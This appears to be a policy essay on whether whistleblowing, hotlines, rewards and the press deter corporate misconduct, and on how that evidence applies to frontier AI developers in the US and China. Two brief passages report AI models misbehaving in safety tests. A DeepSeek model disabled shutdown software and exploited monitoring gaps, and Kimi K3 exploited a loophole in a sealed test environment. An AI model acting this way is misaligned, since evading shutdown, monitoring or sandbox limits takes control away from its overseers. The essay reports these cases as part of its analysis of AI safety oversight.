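Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference* quotes Wilde's explanation, which is that managers learn from a complaint that the SEC or another agency may soon look at them more closely. That is plausible, but employees may be most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and some of those companies would have improved anyway. A control group removes this problem only if its companies were behaving equally badly at the start.

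A leak can also frighten a company's customers. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) found that after customer data first leaked from a bank in a tax haven, depositors suddenly pulled money out of tax havens, and banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value. The most heavily involved banks lost the most, and banks with no known ties to evasion lost nothing. This is good evidence that the leak caused the losses, since a general fall in bank shares would have hit both groups.

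Later leaks had similar but smaller effects. The study measures fear of detection better than honesty, because people who withdraw money from one hiding place may find another. The effects also depended on depositors' fear of a tax authority that could prosecute them.

### Whether busy hotlines are a good sign

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the hotline service that Anthropic uses. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the study cleared up some of the doubt about whether a busy hotline is a good or a bad sign.

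On average, companies with more hotline reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. A 2018 version of the study estimated that one standard deviation more hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

But this is a correlation. A well-run company probably both encourages reports and breaks fewer laws, so installing a hotline at a badly run one may achieve little. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that a hotline could even do harm if nobody punishes the misconduct it reveals. If an AI developer published its number of internal safety reports, a high figure would be mildly reassuring, so a company that fears looking bad has less reason than it might think to hide the number.

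### When losing a job hurts less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied workplace safety, which is closer to AI safety than accounting is. They reasoned that employees fear dismissal less when unemployment benefits are generous. States set their own benefits, so a large increase in one state makes retaliation less harmful to employees there but not elsewhere. After such increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

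The effects were concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where workers had most reason to fear retaliation. That pattern supports the explanation, although states that raise benefits may also be changing in other ways that encourage complaints. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), was also used to acting on what workers told it. Employees trigger more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

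*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that workplaces become less safe when immigration enforcement deters workers from complaining. Foreign AI researchers are paid far more than most of the workers in such studies, but many also depend on their employer for permission to stay in the country.

Laws against retaliatory dismissal can reduce this fear, but Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that such laws improved workplace safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. This may help explain the null result for Sarbanes-Oxley, whose main remedies are reinstatement and back pay.

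Whistleblower protection can also be too easy to claim. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found that fraudulent claims made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter requirements for protection reduced the problem. The experiment left out careers and vested equity, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. The result still supports requiring whistleblowers to reasonably believe their claims, as both SB 53 and S. 1792 do.

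### What happens when a newspaper closes

The best evidence on the press comes from places that lost a local newspaper. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) studied violations at listed companies' local facilities, such as factories, before and after a local newspaper closed. Their sample included 33 daily newspapers in 45 counties. The data on violations came from the research group Good Jobs First, whose database of more than 310,000 enforcement cases covers matters such as pollution, workplace safety and discrimination.

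After a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Heese and colleagues found that local economic conditions didn't explain the increase. Penalties rose much more than violations, so the violations probably became more serious. For example, if facilities had previously committed 1,000 violations and paid $10 million, they would now commit 1,011 and pay $11.52 million, raising the average penalty from $10,000 to about $11,400.

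The study counts only violations that authorities punished. If newspapers had also been tipping off inspectors, some violations would have gone unpunished after a closure, and the true increase in violations would be larger than the study found. Li and Peng's *When Spotlights Fade* has since used newspaper closures to study misconduct by financial advisers.

### The SEC's rewards since 2023

The SEC's programme shows how a well-established reward scheme works. To earn an award, a person must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the totals for 2023 to 2025, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for the year to September 2026.

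| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Recipients | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards dominate these averages. According to Wang, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded in 2026 as of August, and the median award was below $500,000. Most applicants get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the agency denied awards to 275 people in 2025, nearly six times as many as it paid. One whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation and saved staff a lot of time but received no money because the agency hadn't collected any from the offender.

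Falling awards haven't obviously discouraged people from reporting. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips received the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 to 15,000 in a year when total awards fell by more than three-quarters. But people may not yet have noticed that awards fell.

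The number of cases the SEC brings may matter more, because whistleblowers can't be paid for a tip unless the agency acts. Its enforcement actions fell from 583 in 2024 to 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's enforcement leadership says it doesn't measure success by case counts.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

In most of these studies, someone had broken a known rule, and an agency could punish the offender. In the fraud and tax haven cases, exposure also moved share prices, and in some fraud cases whistleblowers received legal rewards. These conditions only partly hold for frontier AI companies.

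| Condition | Frontier AI companies in December 2026 | Probable effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A defined offence | Lying about a safety framework breaks California law, but many dangerous decisions break none | Weaker deterrence, except for false statements |
| An agency able to punish | California can fine and sue; no federal agency can block a release | Weaker deterrence |
| A share price that reacts | Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are listed; OpenAI is not | Weaker deterrence, because investors may not mind a safety shortcut |
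| A reward | Available for exposing securities violations, but not for safety warnings as such | Fewer reports |

The most important difference is that most AI safety decisions have no standard to be judged against, so there is often no offence to report. In other industries, inspectors can compare an unguarded machine with a safety rule, and investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records. The studies apply best to reports that an AI developer has broken its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. New York's and Illinois's laws will add similar duties in January 2027.

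Penalties are also small. Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that SB 53's $10,000 penalty for retaliation will change little by itself, so any effect will have to come from private lawsuits.

Share prices are a less reliable source of pressure on AI developers than on companies exposed for fraud. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, shares fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the exposure, because investors learned that the company's profits or prospects were worse than it had claimed. Investors who learned that an AI developer had cut a safety test short might conclude only that it was launching sooner, with most of the danger falling on other people. They would probably react more strongly if they expected lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks, so there is almost no record of how its investors respond to such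 news.

Existing reward schemes would do little to fill the gap. An employee who stood to lose $2 million in shares would break even only if the SEC collected about $6.7 million and paid the maximum 30%. If California paid the same share of fines under SB 53, the largest award for a single violation would be $300,000. A scheme that paid a fixed sum for important safety disclosures could work without a fine, but someone would have to judge which disclosures were important. The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues is a reason to judge strictly.

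The findings on retaliation are hard to apply to AI labs, because more generous unemployment benefits would hardly matter to AI researchers, who mainly risk their equity and their standing in the industry. Protecting vested shares might have an effect like the one Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found, perhaps a larger one given the sums involved, but nobody has measured it.

Local newspapers could also learn of pollution from residents who saw smoke or a dirty river, whereas reporters who cover AI companies depend on insiders. But frontier developers attract far more reporters than a factory does, so losing one newspaper would reduce scrutiny of OpenAI less than it would reduce scrutiny of a plant in a town with no other paper. The media also exposed a larger share of the biggest frauds than of smaller ones, which suggests that reporters will keep investigating companies of this size.

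None of these studies measures Hirschman's mechanism, the threat that valued staff will leave. That threat is probably stronger at a frontier AI developer than at a factory, where the owner can usually hire replacements. If so, disclosures at AI developers would be more effective than these studies suggest, even where no law has been broken and there is no regulator.

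## The comparison with China

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. People who compare it with China, which has the strongest rivals to the US developers, often claim that whistleblowers, investigative reporters and staff protests barely exist in China as a check on AI companies. This seems right about public warnings. As far as outsiders can tell, no employee of a Chinese developer has resigned over safety and published the reasons, as Jacob Coxon did. But the Chinese government encourages insiders to report their employers to officials, and engineers sometimes post accusations anonymously, including a July 2025 post that embarrassed Huawei.

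### What a leaker risks

Reporters in China need a press card from the state. Rules from 2017 allow only outlets under party or state control to report original news online, while commercial sites may republish stories from approved outlets. Propaganda officials can order editors to drop or delete a story. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons at the end of 2024, more than in any other country.

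Business reporters have more freedom. In July 2024 the Beijing News revealed that tanker trucks had carried fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. The central government investigated, and the authorities fined companies involved, a response that would be level 4 on the scale. So a Chinese newspaper's reporting can lead to penalties for a company, at least when the leadership also wants the problem fixed. This would probably be harder to achieve against an AI developer that officials regard as a national champion.

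In China, the source of such a story faces more danger than an American source would. Disclosing trade secrets can lead to ten years in prison, and since 2021 passing them to a foreign organisation has been a separate crime. The counter-espionage law, which legislators widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. An engineer who sends test results to a foreign reporter can't know whether prosecutors will treat it as a breach of confidence or as spying. American law also punishes the theft of trade secrets, but prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner.

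Even a post that reveals no secrets can be risky. Chinese police often use the offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which carries up to five years in prison. Under a 2013 court interpretation, a post that defames someone with invented facts can become a criminal matter once 5,000 people have viewed it or 500 have shared it. The author may be held in detention while disputing that the facts were invented.

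An employee in trouble would also struggle to find independent help. Trade unions must belong to a single official federation, and foreign nonprofits have had to register with the police since 2017. In 2015 police detained or questioned hundreds of human rights lawyers and their associates, and later that year arrested labour activists in Guangdong. A Chinese equivalent of AIWI would have little chance of operating openly.

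Technical safety groups have more freedom. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a Chinese group's tests of DeepSeek's latest model. The group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Researchers in China can therefore publicly criticize a leading company's product. But they can do this without help from insiders, so their freedom does little to help an employee who knows about a problem in an unreleased model.

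### Reporting to the government

In September 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government departments to set up systems for "whistleblowers" and internal informants. It called for large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. By including risks, the instruction goes further than most US whistleblower law, which usually requires a suspected violation.

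But it is an instruction to officials, and an employee can't sue under it. Narrower rules put parts of it into practice. The market regulator can pay up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a tip about a major violation. The workplace safety law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems. Neither was written with AI in mind. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the law. This would be some help to an employee with evidence of illegal output, but much less to one worried that a model might deceive its developers.

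The State Council's 2019 instruction was meant to bring information to officials, and the case of the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang showed how narrow that idea of whistleblowing could be. Within four months of the instruction, Li warned former classmates in a private chat about a SARS-like illness, and police made him sign a reprimand for spreading untrue statements. After he died of COVID-19, investigators from Beijing found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. An AI researcher who warns other researchers, as Li warned his colleagues, would be in a similar position.

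### Criticism inside Huawei

Some Chinese companies also invite criticism from their own staff. Pekingnology's *A Unique Window into Huawei* describes a Huawei staff forum where employees may post under pseudonyms and which outsiders have been able to read for years. According to a widely quoted 2010 memo, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told executives that the company no longer required departing staff to protect its reputation. If so, Huawei dropped a form of non-disparagement requirement 14 years before OpenAI did.

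In 2017 an employee, Liang Shanguang, pointed out on the forum that code in a Huawei project resembled code on an outside platform, which could mean a leak or plagiarism. Ren promoted Liang two levels, announced the promotion to the whole company and assigned a colleague to protect him from retaliation. Few whistleblowers anywhere are treated so well, but Liang had raised a problem that Huawei's leaders wanted to know about. Employees may not use the forum to discuss wider social questions.

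Other critics of Huawei fared worse. TechCentral's *Huawei faces worker backlash over extreme hours* (2019) reports that an open letter accusing executives of hiding how much overtime employees worked appeared on the internal message board and quickly disappeared. The same year, the case of Li Hongyuan, a former employee, caused an uproar. He had demanded severance pay when Huawei didn't renew his contract, and he spent eight months in detention after the company accused him of extortion, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. The China Project's *Huawei slammed for treatment of former employee* reports that people posted "251" online, for the number of days he was held, and that those comments also disappeared.

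### The Pangu post

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released its language model Pangu Pro MoE as open source (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Yicai). Anyone could then examine the model's parameters, or weights. Four days later an unknown party calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the US code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

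HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the statistical patterns of certain parameters in Huawei's and Alibaba's models, where 1 would be a perfect match, according to Zhang (2025) of the trade site TMTPost. It also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. The correlation means little without knowing how closely unrelated models match on the same test. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which is common and often legal, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused the trained model.

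Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed open-source rules, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived.

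By the afternoon of 6 July a much longer accusation was circulating. Its anonymous author, hw-whistleblower (2025), in *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"), claimed to work on the Pangu team. The post accuses a rival group at Huawei, led by Wang Yunhe, of passing off other companies' models as its own on three occasions:

- The group allegedly made the second version of a 135-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The author says that the original had 107 layers and its supposed successor only 82, and that the code still used the name Qwen.
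- Pangu Pro MoE allegedly came from Qwen 2.5, as HonestAGI had said. Colleagues told the author that the group had trained it on bad data to hide the resemblance.
- For a 718-billion-parameter model, the group allegedly started from DeepSeek's V3 and left "deepseekv3" in the name of a folder.

The author says team members wanted to report the first case through Huawei's internal conduct process, but leaders reportedly stopped them. More senior managers allegedly knew and did nothing because the good results helped them too. If this is true, the system that had rewarded Liang in 2017 failed once the accusation threatened people higher up.

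The post is detailed but unproven. The author lists managers' names, internal unit names and the snacks at Saturday shifts in Suzhou, which makes it plausible that they worked there. But the post contains no documents, and the author admits that some of it is hearsay. They also had a grievance, since they complain that Wang's group took credit for their team's work, and the one large model they defend as original was their own team's. Huawei could check the specific claims against its training records, but outsiders have no access to those.

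The author said they provided no documents because Huawei's security staff would trace them. They also feared for their family's safety and promised to post every day to show that they were all right. On a Chinese-language forum that copied the text, one reader worried that the author would become "the second 251". It is unknown whether Huawei ever identified the author.

### What followed the post

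Censors did not suppress the story. Chinese business and technology outlets covered the technical accusation and Huawei's denial, and a copy of the employee's post was still online in January 2026. Posting on GitHub helped, because Huawei couldn't delete posts there as it could on its own forum. It also helped that the dispute was among Chinese companies and about technical credit, which is less sensitive than criticism of the government.

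Huawei reorganised the Pangu team later in 2025, and Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, took over the model that autumn. Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* reports that the plagiarism claims damaged the brand, and that many in the market took the reorganisation as a sign that senior executives were dissatisfied. But Yu said publicly that the model hadn't performed well enough, which could alone explain the reorganisation. Wang left Huawei in March 2026. Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* doesn't connect his departure to the accusations, and the accusations don't seem to have ruined his career. Li (2026), *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, reports that investors had valued his new company at $100 million by June.

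HonestAGI's paper reached level 1 because Huawei responded to it with a denial. The employee's post came after that denial and has no confirmed result, so it stays at level 0. The post could rise to level 3 if evidence emerged that Huawei reorganised the team because of it.

The alleged wrong in the post was lying about building on an open model, which companies may do if they follow its licence. The post was not a safety warning. Its closest link to safety is that customers who don't know where a model came from can't tell which flaws it may have inherited.

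### Cases about safety

No public case since then involves an insider at a Chinese developer warning about safety. The Future of Life Institute, in evidence collected up to June 2026, found no record of whistleblower cases, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or internal leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai, another leading developer. At Alibaba it found a 2021 case in which an employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The company fired the manager after her post went viral, but later dismissed her for allegedly spreading false information. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicized the matter.

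Outsiders learn about safety problems in Chinese models from other sources. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes how a US company, Frontier Security, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sealed test environment. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The admission is frank, but a founder can choose which problems to disclose.

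Chinese audiences hear from American dissidents. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and overseen safety reports for 12 model launches, published an essay on why he had resigned. 央广网's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), on the website of China's state radio, reported his criticism the next day and also described Coxon's. State media have an obvious motive to publicize trouble at American companies, but Chinese engineers and officials can still learn from these warnings, so the benefits of American openness extend to China.

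### What Chinese developers disclose about their policies

Z.ai gave no substantive answer about whistleblowing in three Future of Life Institute surveys. It chose "Prefer not to answer" in July 2025 and again in late 2025. In 2026 it chose "No changes since last year", which let it skip the rest of the section. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to the 2026 survey. xAI and the French developer Mistral did not respond either, so non-response was not limited to Chinese companies.

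The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at any of the three Chinese companies. It gave DeepSeek and Z.ai 0 out of 10 and Alibaba 0.5, but a zero can just mean that the Institute had no information. Alibaba got its half point for a code of ethics that tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The Institute used a copy that Alibaba filed with US regulators when it listed its shares in New York.

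Stock exchanges may get these companies to disclose more than surveys do. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange's governance code expects companies to have a confidential whistleblowing system or explain why they don't. Such a system could still be designed for reporting fraud and not mention dangerous models.

### Why silence proves little

There are two obvious explanations for the lack of safety whistleblowers in China. Employees may have few serious concerns, or they may have many and keep them private. An invented example shows why it is hard to tell which is true. Suppose that 100 employees have a serious concern and each has an independent 1% chance of making it public. The chance that the public hears nothing is

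0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If only 20 employees have such a concern, the chance of silence is 0.99^20, or about 82%. That is only about twice the chance with 100 concerned employees, so silence is weak evidence that fewer people are worried. If each concerned employee instead had a 10% chance of speaking out, as might be true in a more open country, the chance of silence would be 12% with 20 concerned employees and 0.003% with 100. Silence there would strongly suggest that fewer people were worried.

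Chinese staff could actually have less to report. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies debate. But Thorbecke cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far along China is in using AI to improve AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms. Outsiders searching for Chinese safety warnings might miss some for the same reason.

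Leading Chinese AI companies publish safety results for few of their models, which leaves it unclear how much testing they do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the other models privately. Many of the 857 could also be minor versions, in which case the 3.6% figure would understate how often the companies publish results for their main models.

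### Openness as a reason to prefer a US lead

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI argue that if one country is going to build the most powerful systems first, it should be one where people can complain. They reason that employees will probably be the first to see a dangerous mistake at a frontier developer. In the United States, employees can tell the public, and voters, courts and customers can then force a correction. In China, the same mistake might stay hidden until it caused a disaster.

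The first two steps are fairly convincing. Coxon criticized his former employers under his own name to a very large audience, while the person who wrote the Pangu post made a much less serious accusation and was afraid to attach any documents.

The claim that complaints lead to corrections is weaker. American reports of rushed safety tests mostly led to statements, and a country gains little safety from warnings that its companies can ignore. The argument also supports an American lead only if the United States doesn't gain it by cutting safety work. Thorbecke objects to politicians who use China as a "boogeyman" to excuse inaction, since China already regulates AI heavily.

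China's government can also discipline companies without waiting for a whistleblower. Developers of many public AI services must pass a security assessment and register the services before launch. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, whereas the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If Chinese leaders decided that a model was too dangerous, they could probably stop it within days.

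But officials would first have to know about the danger, and a company has as much reason to hide bad test results from them as from reporters. Rewards for insiders are one answer, and the 2019 instruction suggests that the State Council understood the problem. The other weakness is that nobody outside the government can correct it when the government itself is the source of the danger, for example by ordering a reckless military use of AI. An American employee can at least go to Congress, the courts or the press.

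Labs can be open about their models as well as their staff. HonestAGI could examine Pangu because Huawei had published the model's parameters, as many Chinese developers do. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run the same comparison on their leading models. Published parameters and insider accounts can't replace each other, because parameters let outsiders test what a model does, while insiders can explain what executives knew when they released it.

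The American advantage could shrink as the government begins to treat AI as a security matter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. OpenAI already cites national security when it bars staff from revealing trade secrets. If the government classified the test results of frontier models, an employee who gave them to a reporter could face prison under the Espionage Act, and the federal whistleblower law's protection for disclosures to the press wouldn't apply. The employee could still go to an inspector general or to members of Congress with the right clearance. That is closer to what China's State Council had in mind in 2019 than to what the right to warn letter called for.
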